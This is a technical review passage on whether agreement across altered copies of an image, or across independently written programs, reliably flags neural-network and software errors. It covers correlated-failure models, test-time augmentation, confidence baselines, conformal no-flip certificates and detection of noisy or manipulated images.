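*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It used 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the initial tests. In a million random test cases, at least two programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

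Under the specification, each program must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so it needs the smallest circle that encloses them. Most of the faulty programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger when the points lie almost in a line. Changing the language or AI system often made no difference. Among pairs of programs in different languages that both failed at least once, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same test cases.

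Ron and colleagues nevertheless consider the method useful, because the mean number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for majority votes among three. Much of this drop comes from voting out the errors unique to one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of all individual failures. The worst group of three still failed on 419 cases, close to the count for a typical faulty program, because a vote cannot remove a mistake that two members share.

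### A model of one network on two views

Eckhardt and Lee developed a mathematical model of why independently written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Chen and May (2014) describe it in *A Diversity Model Based on Failure Distribution*. Each input has a difficulty, which is the probability that a program chosen at random from all those that could have been written fails on it. Many programs are likely to fail on the difficult inputs, so failures coincide even if the teams never communicate.

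The model can also describe one network if the monitor picks a random view instead of a random program. A view is permitted if it comes from an alteration that changes the correct output in a known way. Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that the network errs on a random permitted view of scene $x$. In data diversity terms, $\theta(x)$ is the share of the scene's permitted views that lie inside the network's failure region. A value of 0.1 means the network errs on one view in ten, and a value of 1 means it errs on all of them.

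Now suppose the monitor draws two views of the same scene, and draws them independently once the scene is given. The network errs on both with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all scenes gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

$E[\theta]$ is the network's ordinary error rate, and its square is the rate at which both views would fail if their errors were independent. The variance measures how unevenly the errors are spread over scenes. Because the variance can't be negative, the two views fail together at least as often as they would under independence, and the two rates are equal only if every scene is equally difficult.

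Littlewood, Popov and colleagues made a similar transfer in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, where they used a model of this type to study combinations of fault-finding methods. The model is also easier to apply to a network than to programs. Chen and May object that no one can generate the whole population of programs that the original model refers to, but an engineer with labelled images can easily generate many views of each scene, run the network on them and estimate $\theta$ directly.

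### Two networks with the same error rate

Consider two networks that each err on 5% of views.

In case A, $\theta$ is 0.05 for every scene. Both views fail with probability $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, or in 0.25% of scenes.

In case B, $\theta$ is 1 in 4% of scenes and about 0.0104 in the other 96%. The error rate is again $0.04 + 0.96 \times 0.0104 = 0.05$. Both views fail with probability $0.04 \times 1^2 + 0.96 \times 0.0104^2 \approx 0.0401$, which is 16 times the probability in case A.

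Assume for now that two wrong outputs always match, as they do when a detector misses the same pedestrian twice. The views then agree if the network is wrong on both or right on both, and the chance of error after agreement is

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{agreement}) = \frac{E[\theta^2]}{E[\theta^2] + E[(1-\theta)^2]}$$

This is 0.0025/0.905 in case A and about 0.0401/0.9802 in case B.

| | Case A | Case B |
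|---|---|---|
| Error rate on a single view | 5% | 5% |
| Both views fail | 0.25% | 4.01% |
| The two views disagree | 9.5% | 1.98% |
| Share of errors on the first view that the comparison flags | 95% | 20% |
| Error rate when the views agree | 0.28% | 4.1% |

The same check is excellent for one network and nearly useless for the other, although both score the same on an ordinary accuracy test. The disagreement rate can also mislead. In case B, the two runs disagree in only 1.98% of scenes, the same rate as for a network with a uniform error rate of 1% ($2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0198$). An engineer with only unlabelled images therefore can't tell a network that errs on 1% of views from one that errs on 5%.

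Adding views doesn't solve the problem. With seven views, the network errs on all of them in less than one in a billion scenes in case A, but still in 4% of scenes in case B. With extra views, the rule of Di Giandomenico and colleagues is also safe only to the extent that its proviso holds. At least two of three outputs are wrong in about 0.7% of scenes in case A and 4.0% in case B.

Under the same model, half of all alarms are false, meaning that the first output was right, because either view is equally likely to be the wrong one. The image shifts used by Wani and colleagues came close to this even split, changing right answers to wrong ones only slightly more often than the reverse.

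When both outputs are wrong, they may still differ, which lets the monitor detect the error. A classifier might call a cyclist a pedestrian in one view and a motorcycle in the other. If half of all joint errors differ in this way, the error rate after agreement in case B falls from 4.1% to about 2.1%. Comparison helps more with a thousand-label classifier, which can be wrong in many ways, than with a detector, which returns the same empty result each time it misses an object.

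### When the two views are not interchangeable

A real monitor rarely draws two independent views. One is always the original image, and the other is often a close copy. If the original lies deep inside a failure region, a slightly blurred copy may also lie inside it, even if the network would succeed on most other permitted views. The probability that both views fail is then higher than $E[\theta^2]$. If the alteration changes nothing, as when a small rotation left Kalita and Singh's retinal scans intact, every error repeats.

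Views can also complement each other. Chen and May describe an extension by Littlewood and Miller in which the two programs come from different populations, each with its own pattern of difficulty. Applied to an original image and one type of altered copy, it gives each view its own error probability, $\theta_1(x)$ and $\theta_2(x)$:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_1]\,E[\theta_2] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

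A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose half of all scenes are dark, and a network errs on the original image in 9% of dark scenes and 1% of bright ones. On a brightened copy the rates are reversed, because brightening reveals detail in dark scenes and washes out bright ones. Each view then has an error rate of 5%. If the two views' errors are independent within each kind of scene, both fail in $0.09 \times 0.01 = 0.09\%$ of scenes, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent across all scenes.

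These numbers are invented, but Bishop describes a real case of negative dependence in software. Researchers switched individual faults on and off in separately written reactor-protection programs and measured how often each pair of faults caused a joint failure. Some pairs did so far more often than they would have if the faults were independent, and others far less often. In the pairs with strong negative dependence, one fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, and the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0. Since the correct answer was the same for both programs, the two faults could never make both programs wrong at once.

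An engineer should therefore choose alterations for which the network tends to succeed on the copy where it fails on the original. An alteration that produces many disagreements may do so by adding errors to the copy, which causes false alarms.

### Bias and scatter

Some networks output a number, such as the distance to a pedestrian, so "right" and "wrong" are matters of degree. Their output on view $k$ of a scene has three parts:

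$$z_k = \text{truth} + \text{bias} + \text{scatter}_k$$

The bias is the network's average error over all permitted views of that scene, after the software has mapped the outputs back to the original image. The scatter is whatever remains on a particular view. Subtracting one output from another removes everything the two have in common:

$$z_1 - z_2 = \text{scatter}_1 - \text{scatter}_2$$

Subtracting one output from the other cancels the true value, so the comparison needs no labels, but it also cancels any bias the two runs share. Suppose a pedestrian stands 20 metres away and the network returns 23.1 metres for the original image and 22.9 for the copy. The outputs differ by only 0.2 metres, but both are wrong by about 3. Averaging them gives 23.0 metres, which still contains the whole bias.

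The alteration determines which errors cancel. If a detector places every box four pixels too far to the right, it does the same on a mirrored copy of the image, and mirroring those boxes back puts them four pixels too far to the left. The two sets of boxes then lie eight pixels apart. If the detector instead places every box four pixels too low, the boxes are too low in both views and coincide. A left-right flip therefore turns a sideways error into scatter but leaves a vertical error as bias.

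A comparison may still reveal something about bias if scenes with a large bias also tend to have a large scatter. This could happen if unfamiliar objects make the network both inaccurate and unstable. The equation doesn't guarantee this correlation, so engineers have to test for it on labelled data for each network.

### Why the small probabilities don't multiply

The case for treating agreement as strong evidence often takes the following form:

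1. On a random view of a random scene, the network errs with a small probability $p$.
2. Two views can agree on a wrong answer only if the network errs on both.
3. The errors on the two views are independent, so the network errs on both with probability $p^2$.
4. Therefore, when the views agree, the answer is wrong with a probability of only about $p^2$.

The first premise is a measurement, and the second is true by definition. The conclusion would follow if the third premise held. In case A, $p^2$ is 0.25%, close to the exact figure of 0.28%. The third premise fails because it treats the second view as a fresh test, although both views show the same scene to the same network. If the network erred on the first view, the scene is probably difficult, and an error on the second becomes more likely. In case B, the chance of an error on the second view rises from 5% to 80%.

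A network's failures on an image and on a mirrored or brightened copy aren't necessarily independent, even though nearly every pixel differs. Similarly, Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately, but their programs still failed on some of the same inputs.

If each view has an error rate of $p$, the probability that both fail lies between $p^2$ and $p$. For an error rate of 5%, that is between 0.25% and 5%. As long as the error rate is below one half, agreement between two independently drawn views can't make an error more likely than it was before the comparison, but it may leave the probability almost unchanged.

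The failures of two separately trained networks may not be independent either, because some scenes are harder than others. But each network has its own $\theta(x)$, so one has more chance of succeeding where the other fails.

### What safety standards require

Safety standards require engineers to demonstrate independence. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, covers design diversity under the name "multiple-version dissimilar software". According to the passage quoted in NASA's training material (NASA, 2022), this technique "may avoid some sources of common errors between the components". Engineers can't conclude from this wording that the technique avoids all common errors or that the remaining errors are independent.

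ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls failures dependent if the probability that they occur together is not the product of their separate probabilities. It distinguishes common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several elements, from cascading failures, in which one element's failure causes another's. Engineers may divide a demanding safety requirement between two redundant elements and develop each to a lower integrity level only if an analysis of dependent failures shows that the elements are sufficiently independent. Duplicated software generally doesn't qualify, because both copies contain the same design mistakes.

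By that definition, a network's errors on two views of a scene are dependent failures whenever the variance of $\theta$ is above zero, because the network itself is their common cause. A second run may still be worthwhile as a monitor, but an engineer has to measure its detection rate to establish its value, and can't calculate that rate by squaring the network's error rate.

Direct measurement is impractical when the claimed failure rate is extremely low. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify the independence of separately written programs at such low rates, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments. Suppose a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 in a single view, and its developer claims that it misses only 1 in a million in both of two views. To support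 this claim with 95% confidence, the developer would need about three million independent labelled examples with no joint misses.

The two cases are much easier to tell apart at an error rate of 5%, where a modest test set is enough. Among 1,000 labelled scenes, case A would produce two or three joint failures on average and case B about 40. The result applies only to scenes like those in the test set, since a new city or season can bring scenes that the network gets wrong in every view.

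## Altered copies of one image, compared with the network's own confidence

A second run on an altered copy is useful only if it reveals errors that the confidence from the first run does not. Bahat and colleagues argued in 2019 that it does. They observed that mirroring a photograph from left to right usually changes a classifier's output little if the original label was correct, and tends to change it more if the label was wrong. Their simplest detector rejects the label if the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two outputs is above a threshold.

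The comparison between this score and plain confidence used natural errors, which are mistakes on photographs that nobody has manipulated. The largest test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and a classifier with 81% accuracy. STL-10 and CIFAR-100 are smaller collections with 10 and 100 classes. The learned detector in the last column is the small network that takes the logits for the original and five altered copies as input. All values are AUROC.

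| Classifier | Confidence | Flip divergence | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.842 | 0.852 | 0.875 |
| STL-10 | 0.806 | 0.814 | 0.846 |
| STL-10, extra training against manipulated images | 0.813 | 0.801 | 0.868 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.834 | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-100, extra training against manipulated images | 0.842 | 0.825 | 0.869 |

The mirrored copy helped only slightly on ImageNet, where flip divergence correctly ranked about one more pair of photographs in 100 than confidence did. The tables give no margins of error, and flip divergence did worse than confidence on the two classifiers with extra training.

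### How much of the larger gain comes from the copies

The learned detector, which scored 0.875, has two advantages over confidence besides the altered copies. It uses the 20 highest logits instead of one probability, and it is trained on labelled examples of the classifier's errors. A year earlier, Bahat and Shakhnarovich had isolated the effect of these two advantages by training the same kind of detector on the logits of the original image alone. It reached 0.866 on ImageNet. Of the 0.033 gain over confidence, about 0.024 therefore came from making better use of the run on the original image, and only 0.009 from the five extra runs on altered copies.

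Flip divergence, at 0.852, beats confidence but falls short of what the original logits alone can provide, so its lead over confidence doesn't show that the mirrored copy holds any information missing from the first run. It still has a practical advantage, because it needs no labelled errors for training.

On STL-10, most of the gain over confidence came from the altered copies. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.807. A learned detector reached 0.813 with the original logits alone, 0.834 with the mirrored copy added, and 0.846 with all five copies. On CIFAR-100, the learned detector and the copies contributed about equally to the gain. Altered copies can therefore contain useful information, at least for some classifiers and with a detector trained to extract it.

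The amount by which the output changes may be the wrong thing to extract from an altered copy. Bahat and Shakhnarovich tested each alteration separately on STL-10, and the divergence after turning the image grey had an AUROC of only 0.708, far below that of the network's confidence. Removing colour presumably changes the output for many correctly classified images too. The grey copy's output was still informative to the learned detector, whose AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.822 when it received the grey copy's logits along with the original's.

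### A test across 201 evaluations

Kalita and Singh tested when agreement across altered copies adds information beyond the network's own confidence. They used the six mild alterations described earlier and four image datasets: CIFAR-10, STL-10, OCTMNIST (retinal scans) and Intel-Scene (photographs of landscapes and streets). They scored 1,000 images in each evaluation. They ran every setting with three random seeds, which changed the selection of images, the noise and, where they trained part of the network themselves, the training.

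Their consistency score combines label stability $S$ and confidence deviation $D$:

$$C = \alpha S + (1-\alpha)(1-D)$$

With the default weight of $\alpha = 0.5$, a network that keeps its label on five of six copies and changes its confidence by 0.06 on average scores $0.5 \times 0.83 + 0.5 \times 0.94 \approx 0.89$.

The 201 evaluations cover five groups of models. In the "frozen" groups, the network keeps the weights it learned on ImageNet, and only a new final layer learns the classes of the new dataset. One of these groups is a mixed set of 13 networks with a wider range of designs. Another group contains 14 networks that other researchers trained from start to finish on CIFAR-10. The remaining 36 evaluations use small ensembles, where the consistency score also performed worse than confidence. The table gives the AUROC for the other four groups.

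| Models | Evaluations | Confidence | Margin | Consistency score | Label stability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Mixed set of 13 networks | 39 | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 | 0.704 |

Confidence did better than the consistency score in every group. For the frozen convolutional networks, the difference was 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073), and confidence did better in all 16 combinations of network and dataset. The gap was smallest for the networks trained on CIFAR-10, but the consistency score still did better in only 3 of 42 evaluations there.

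Self-agreement could be useful without beating confidence overall if it caught the errors on which the network is confident, since confidence lets those through. Bahat and Shakhnarovich show one such error, an STL-10 image that the classifier gets wrong with a confidence close to 1 although its outputs vary widely between copies. Kalita and Singh's data suggest that this is not the usual pattern. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90 (about 600 images per evaluation, of which about 15 were wrong), label stability was at chance, with an AUROC of 0.508. The consistency score reached 0.692, but the margin, which needs no second run, reached 0.773.

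They also tested whether combining the scores is useful. Adding label stability to a statistical model that predicted errors from confidence and margin raised its AUROC by 0.001. Adding confidence deviation as well made the model slightly worse than it was with confidence and margin alone.

The score's design might explain the poor result, so Kalita and Singh tried several variants. Replacing confidence deviation with total variation, which also registers a switch between classes, raised the AUROC for the frozen convolutional networks from 0.819 to 0.828. The best variant reached 0.833, still more than 0.04 below confidence. Changing the weight $\alpha$ made almost no difference. On the networks trained on CIFAR-10, they also measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence, as Bahat and colleagues did, but with the six mild alterations instead of a flip, and it did not beat confidence either.

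When Kalita and Singh increased the strength of all six alterations in steps, the consistency score's AUROC fell from 0.903 at the mildest level to 0.755 at the strongest. Stronger alterations probably also change the network's labels for many images it had classified correctly.

Even a barely trained network can get a high consistency score. Kalita and Singh trained one final layer for only 50 steps. It classified 79% of images correctly, but its average confidence was 0.255. That confidence was low on every copy and so hardly changed between them, which gave an average consistency score of 0.945, compared with 0.955 for a fully trained version. The consistency score therefore could not reveal that the network's confidence was far too low.

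### Why the margin already predicts most label changes

Kalita and Singh explain these results with an inequality about logits. Let $z$ be the logits for the original image, $z'$ the logits for the copy, and $\gamma$ the margin on the original. The displacement $\Delta = z' - z$ lists how much each logit changed, and its length $\|\Delta\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose the network predicts class $a$ on the original and a different class $b$ on the copy.

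1. On the original, class $a$ leads every other class by at least the margin, so $z_a - z_b \ge \gamma$.
2. On the copy, class $b$ has caught up with class $a$ or overtaken it, so $z'_b \ge z'_a$.
3. The alteration must therefore have closed a gap of at least $\gamma$, which means $\Delta_b - \Delta_a \ge \gamma$.
4. For any two numbers $u$ and $v$, $|u| + |v| \le \sqrt{2}\sqrt{u^2 + v^2}$. The change in the gap is therefore at most $\sqrt{2}\sqrt{\Delta_a^2 + \Delta_b^2}$, and this is at most $\sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|$.

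Together, the steps give a condition that every label change must satisfy:

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|$$

In the earlier example, the logits are 4 for "pedestrian", 2 for "cyclist" and 1 for "car", so the margin is 2. If the logits on the copy are 2.9, 3.0 and 1.1, the label changes to "cyclist". The displacement is (−1.1, +1.0, +0.1) and its length is about 1.49, so $\sqrt{2} \times 1.49 \approx 2.11$, just above the margin. A displacement shorter than about 1.41 could not have changed this label, whatever its direction. The inequality follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for every classifier and every alteration.

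The condition is necessary for the label to change but not sufficient, because a long displacement that raises all the logits equally doesn't change the label. The condition still identifies the two quantities that matter, the margin and the displacement. The first run already provides the margin, so the copy can add new information only through the displacement.

This leads to what Kalita and Singh call the redundancy condition. Imagine two images for which the network returns identical logits, although it is right about one and wrong about the other. If the alterations tend to move the logits of both images in the same way, watching them move gives no clue as to which label is wrong. In formal terms, if the displacements are independent of correctness once the original logits are known, then

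$$P(\text{correct} \mid z, S, D) = P(\text{correct} \mid z)$$

Agreement across altered copies adds information to the logits only if alterations change the network's outputs differently for correctly and wrongly classified images that have the same original logits. Otherwise, no score built from the logits, label stability and confidence deviation can have a higher AUROC than the best possible score built from the logits alone.

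"The best possible score" here may be something other than confidence. In the ImageNet experiment, a detector trained on the original logits reached 0.866, while confidence reached 0.842. Flip divergence could therefore beat confidence on ImageNet even if the redundancy condition held exactly.

To test the condition, Kalita and Singh sorted the images in each of the 84 evaluations of frozen networks into ten groups with similar margins. Within each group, they checked whether the average length of an image's displacement separated correct from wrong predictions. The AUROC was 0.515, barely better than guessing, and was above 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 evaluations. Label stability had an AUROC of 0.535 within the groups. Correctly and wrongly classified images with similar margins therefore moved about equally far, and images with small margins were more likely to change labels because a shorter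 displacement was enough to change them.

The condition can fail when something has corrupted the original output. Kalita and Singh found that consistency helped on images with added noise and on deliberately manipulated ones.

Their test also leaves a possibility open on ordinary images, because it compared images with similar margins, not identical logits, and measured how far the logits moved but not in which direction. Shifts of the same size can either strengthen or weaken the predicted class.

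### Why averaging can help where disagreement does not

One score based on altered copies beat confidence in Kalita and Singh's experiments. For the networks trained on CIFAR-10, they averaged the class probabilities over mirrored and slightly shifted copies and used the highest averaged probability as the score. Its AUROC was 0.939, compared with 0.920 for the confidence on the original image. Before these tests, they had predicted that no consistency-type score would beat confidence on ordinary images, and they report the result as a partial failure of that prediction.

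The average over altered copies can be informative even when the disagreement between them isn't, as in this invented example. A network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.80 on each of two original images. The table shows its outputs on three altered copies of each.

| | Probability on the three copies | Average of all four views | Mean change from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.92, 0.93, 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
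| Image B | 0.68, 0.67, 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.13 |

The predicted label never changes, so label stability is 1 for both images, and the mean size of the change in confidence is also the same. A monitor based on disagreement therefore can't distinguish the two images. The average confidence can, because it reflects the direction of the change. Confidence in the label is higher on the copies than on the original for image A, and lower for image B.

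Kalita and Singh describe averaging over several views as a way to estimate the probabilities better, and agreement between views as only a second, noisier estimate of them. Averaging reduces the scatter in the outputs, while disagreement measures only that scatter and ignores the level around which the outputs vary. Kalita and Singh also found that, at a given margin, scatter was hardly larger on images the network gets wrong, so it is of little use as a warning.

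The learned detector of Bahat and Shakhnarovich may have benefited in the same way. It receives the logits from every copy, so it can learn to average them rather than measure their disagreement. This would explain why the grey copies improved the detector even though the divergence they caused was a poor score. Neither of their papers tests this explanation.

Averaging did not help in the mixed set of 13 networks, where averaged and ordinary confidence both had an AUROC of 0.865. Kalita and Singh also measured how often the label stayed the same on the same mirrored and shifted images, which allows a fairer comparison between the two uses of copies. That agreement score had an AUROC of only 0.742.

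In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a transformer to report findings such as an enlarged heart. They tested both networks on X-rays from the hospital that had supplied the training images and from two other sources. Between 47% and 66% of the reported findings were false. Here too, both scores came from the same two runs, one on the original X-ray and one on its mirror image. The first score was the difference between the two runs' probabilities for a finding. The second was how far the average of those probabilities was above the threshold for reporting the finding.

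The score based on the average was the best single score in five of the six combinations of network and source, with AUROC values between 0.646 and 0.685. In the sixth, agreement did slightly better, with 0.616 against 0.607. Although these values are modest, keeping only the half of the convolutional network's findings with the highest averaged score lowered the share of false findings in the Vietnamese X-rays from 57% to 42%.

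Averaging can also remove errors that appear on only some copies, because their average is low, but it doesn't remove errors that appear on all of them. FleXray, a segmentation system that outlines bones and other structures in X-rays, sometimes marks structures that aren't in the image. *FleXray* (2026) reports that averaging a single network's output over 16 altered copies lowered the number of these false structures from 3.64 to 2.35 per image. The overlap between predicted and true outlines barely changed, even when an ensemble of five networks was added to the averaging.

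Averaging assumes that the network's average prediction over altered copies is close to its prediction on the original, an assumption that *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) states as a formula. In experiments with small medical images, this assumption failed systematically, and averaging could make classification worse. If blurring biases a network towards one type of cell, for instance, averaging its predictions over a hundred blurred copies will not remove the bias. An engineer should therefore check on labelled images that averaging helps before relying on the averaged confidence.

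The averaged output and the disagreement also reflect different kinds of doubt. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) computes both from six flipped and rotated versions of an image. For each pixel, the variance measures how much the probability differs between versions, and the entropy of the average measures how undecided the averaged prediction is. If the network gives a pixel a probability of 0.5 of belonging to a blood vessel in all six versions, the variance is zero, even though the prediction is completely undecided. If it instead gives a probability of 1 in three versions and 0 in the other three, the variance reaches its maximum of 0.25. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so the entropy is equally high. A monitor that uses the entropy can therefore catch both pixels, including the first, which the variance alone would miss.

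### A certificate of stability

If the margin predicts most label changes, software can often tell from the first run that the extra runs would change nothing. Kalita and Singh turn this into a rule they call a no-flip certificate, which works as follows:

1. Collect a set of images from the camera or source in question. They need no labels.
2. Run the network on each image and its six altered copies, and record $R$, which is $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of the largest displacement.
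3. Choose an acceptable risk $\beta$, and set a threshold that about a share $1-\beta$ of the recorded values do not exceed. With 1,000 images and $\beta = 0.05$, the threshold is the 951st smallest value of $R$.
4. For a new image, run the network once and certify the label if the margin is above the threshold.

The inequality implies that an alteration can change a certified label only if the new image's $R$ is at least as large as its margin, and therefore larger than the threshold. Its $R$ must then be larger than those of at least 951 of the 1,000 earlier images. If the new image comes from the same source as the earlier ones, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the probability that it falls in the top 50 of 1,001 is just under 5%. Drawing a guarantee from the ranking of past cases in this way is called conformal prediction.

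The certificate guarantees that the probability of an image being both certified and unstable is at most $\beta$. The measured rate stayed below this limit in all 84 evaluations of frozen networks. At $\beta = 0.05$, the rule certified 23.2% of images on average, and about 0.02% of all images were certified and then received a different label.

The limit is a share of all images, not just of the certified ones. At $\beta = 0.05$ the frozen convolutional networks received certificates for only 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images, so the guarantee would have held even if every certified label had changed. The measured rates are much more reassuring than the guarantee. The frozen transformers, whose margins on STL-10 are large compared with their displacements, received certificates for 63.5% of that dataset's images.

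The certificate also does not guarantee that a label is correct. Certified labels were right more often than uncertified ones (98.9% versus 82.6%) because a label with a large margin is usually correct. The other 1.1% of certified labels were wrong, and almost none of them would have changed under any of the six alterations, because their margins were large too.

A monitor could still use the rule to save computation by skipping the extra runs for certified images. The guarantee covers only the alterations used to set the threshold, and only images from the same source as the calibration images. If a camera took the calibration images in summer and its scene is now covered in snow, an engineer would have to collect new calibration images.

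### From classifiers to object detectors

Kalita and Singh's study is a preprint that covers only classification, and its images are at most 150 pixels wide before the software enlarges them for the network. The result may not carry over to a detector on a car, which processes much larger images with many objects and can fail by returning no box at all. A direct test would compare two ways of ranking a detector's reported boxes by reliability, one using each box's own score and the other using how consistently the box reappears on altered copies. Recent studies of detectors address related questions instead.

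Confidence is a weaker baseline on some detection tasks than on ImageNet. Yatbaz and colleagues tried two confidence-based scores for predicting whether a lidar detector had missed something in a frame. At their operating thresholds, both scores flagged almost every frame and passed only 1.0% and 4.2% of the frames in which the detector had missed nothing. A check based on altered copies would have less to beat there, but they did not test one, and scoring a whole frame is a different task from ranking its individual boxes.

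In *Cumulative Consensus Score*, Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025) used altered copies to decide which of two object detectors works better on a given image. They made nine copies of each image by mildly changing its brightness, contrast, noise, sharpness or colour, and ran both detectors on all of them. For every pair of copies, their method matches the boxes a detector found and averages the overlap (IoU) between matched boxes. Each detector's score is the average over all pairs, and the detector with the higher score should be the better one.

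The test used 1,000 street images from KITTI, a driving dataset with labelled objects. The true ranking of the detectors came from comparing their output with the labels using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number. In the main comparison, the consensus score, which measures agreement between the altered copies, picked the same detector as F1 on 95% of the images kept for analysis. Mean confidence did so on 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

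The 95% applies to only 130 of the 1,000 images. Manoharan and colleagues left out every image on which the two detectors had nearly equal F1 scores or nearly equal consensus scores. F1 requires labels, so an operator without them could leave out images only on the basis of consensus scores. The calibration figures imply that about 160 further images had clearly different consensus scores but nearly equal F1 scores. The operator would therefore keep about 290 images, and the consensus score would identify a detector that was clearly better by F1 on about 124 of them, or 43%. In another comparison, between a detector after one round of training and the same design after fifty, the consensus score agreed with F1 on only 73% of the images kept.

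Two properties of the score would also cause trouble in a monitor. It averages the overlap of matched boxes only, so if a detector finds a car and a pedestrian in one copy but only the car in the next, the missing pedestrian doesn't lower the score. It is also zero when the detector finds nothing in any copy, so an image of an empty road gets the worst possible score even if the detector is right. This second property may explain some of the score's success on KITTI, since a detector that finds nothing on a busy street scores zero on both consensus and F1.

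The most useful signal from altered copies may be how often an object disappears. *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation* (2026) used altered copies to check a network that outlines polyps, growths on the lining of the bowel. The network failed on an image if its outline overlapped too little with the true one. The study compared several signals from the copies, including the share of pixels on which the outlines differed and the entropy of the predictions. The number of copies on which the network found no polyp was the best signal for detecting failures.

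Agreement can also be measured within a single run of a detector. For each supposed object, the detector keeps the best of many overlapping candidate boxes. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (2025) uses the overlap between the kept box and the discarded candidates to estimate a detector's average precision without labels. In its data, a higher consistency score went with lower average precision. The paper's explanation is that low-confidence candidates cluster where there is no real object. An engineer who uses a consistency score for a detector therefore has to check on labelled images whether a high score indicates good or poor detection.

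## Noisy, shifted and manipulated images

On ordinary photographs, altered copies add little information beyond the original logits, because images with the same logits respond alike to the alterations whether the network is right or wrong about them. This pattern can fail when a disturbance in the image has pushed the logits towards a wrong class and the alteration partly undoes that push.

The simplest case is noise, which in poor light makes each pixel of a camera image slightly too bright or too dark at random. A classifier trained on clean photographs may treat these specks as texture and return a wrong class with high confidence. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, so their random errors partly cancel, while an object that covers many pixels hardly changes.

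Even the mild blur that Kalita and Singh use removes about a third of the noise, if the noise is independent from pixel to pixel. The blur gives the central pixel a weight of about 0.62 and spreads the rest over its eight neighbours. This multiplies the standard deviation of the noise by the square root of the sum of the squared weights, here 0.64.

Suppose a classifier returns "pedestrian" with a confidence of 0.9 for two noisy images, one of a pedestrian and one of a bush. After blurring, the confidence is 0.88 for the pedestrian and 0.3 for the bush. An answer that changes after blurring was probably caused by the noise, but blurring also removes real detail that a correct answer may have depended on.

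The idea goes back to *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), which proposed a way to detect adversarial examples, images that have been altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network err. The method, called feature squeezing, reduces the number of colour levels in an image or smooths it, and rejects the image if the network's output changes by more than a threshold. The rationale is that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers exploit the surplus.

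Xu and colleagues state two conditions for this to work. Squeezing must reverse the disturbance in manipulated images, and it must leave the predictions for ordinary images nearly unchanged. Their measurements for smoothing over windows of two by two pixels show how far it meets both:

| Dataset | Manipulated images: correct before and after smoothing | Ordinary images: correct before and after smoothing |
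|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.3% → 77.3% | 94.8% → 89.3% |
| ImageNet | 2.8% → 68.1% | 69.7% → 65.4% |

Smoothing repaired most of the manipulated images. On CIFAR-10, however, at least 5.5% of ordinary images lost a correct label when smoothed, and each of these could cause a false alarm.

### Noise, blur and weather

Kalita and Singh tested whether the same mechanism works for ordinary noise. They used CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, to the CIFAR-10 test photographs. The corruptions fall into four families: noise, blur, weather and digital faults. The 14 CIFAR-10 networks were trained only on clean photographs.

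Across all corruptions, the consistency score was again slightly worse than confidence at separating right from wrong predictions, with an AUROC of 0.828 against 0.835. But on the four kinds of noise, its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. It was about 0.04 lower on blurred images, and close to the margin's or lower on weather and digital corruptions.

On noisy images, a score based on the blurred copy alone reached 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. The full score had a smaller lead over the margin, so including the other five alterations seems to have made it less accurate. This is plausible because brightening a noisy image or adding more noise to it doesn't undo the disturbance. A similar problem may explain the loss on blurred images, since none of the six alterations restores lost detail and a second blur removes more of it.

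Consistency features helped most where the networks were most overconfident. Kalita and Singh measured overconfidence as average confidence minus accuracy. Under noise it averaged 0.38; a network with that gap might be 88% confident on average but right only half the time. They also fitted a model that predicts errors from confidence and consistency together, and measured how much the consistency features raised its AUROC. Across the 19 corruptions, this gain had a rank correlation of 0.88 with overconfidence.

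### A shift nobody prepared for

The combining model has to learn from labelled images how much weight to give each signal. Its gain under noise depended heavily on which images those were:

| Labelled images used to fit the combining model | Gain in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same corruption | about +0.13 |
| All other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | +0.067 |
| Only the families other than noise | +0.002 |
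| Clean images only | +0.009 |

Consistency adds almost nothing to confidence on clean images, so a model fitted on them gives it almost no weight, even when the test images are noisy. Fitting the model on other corruptions can make its results worse. When Kalita and Singh left the blur family out of the fitting and then tested on it, the consistency features lowered the AUROC by 0.046.

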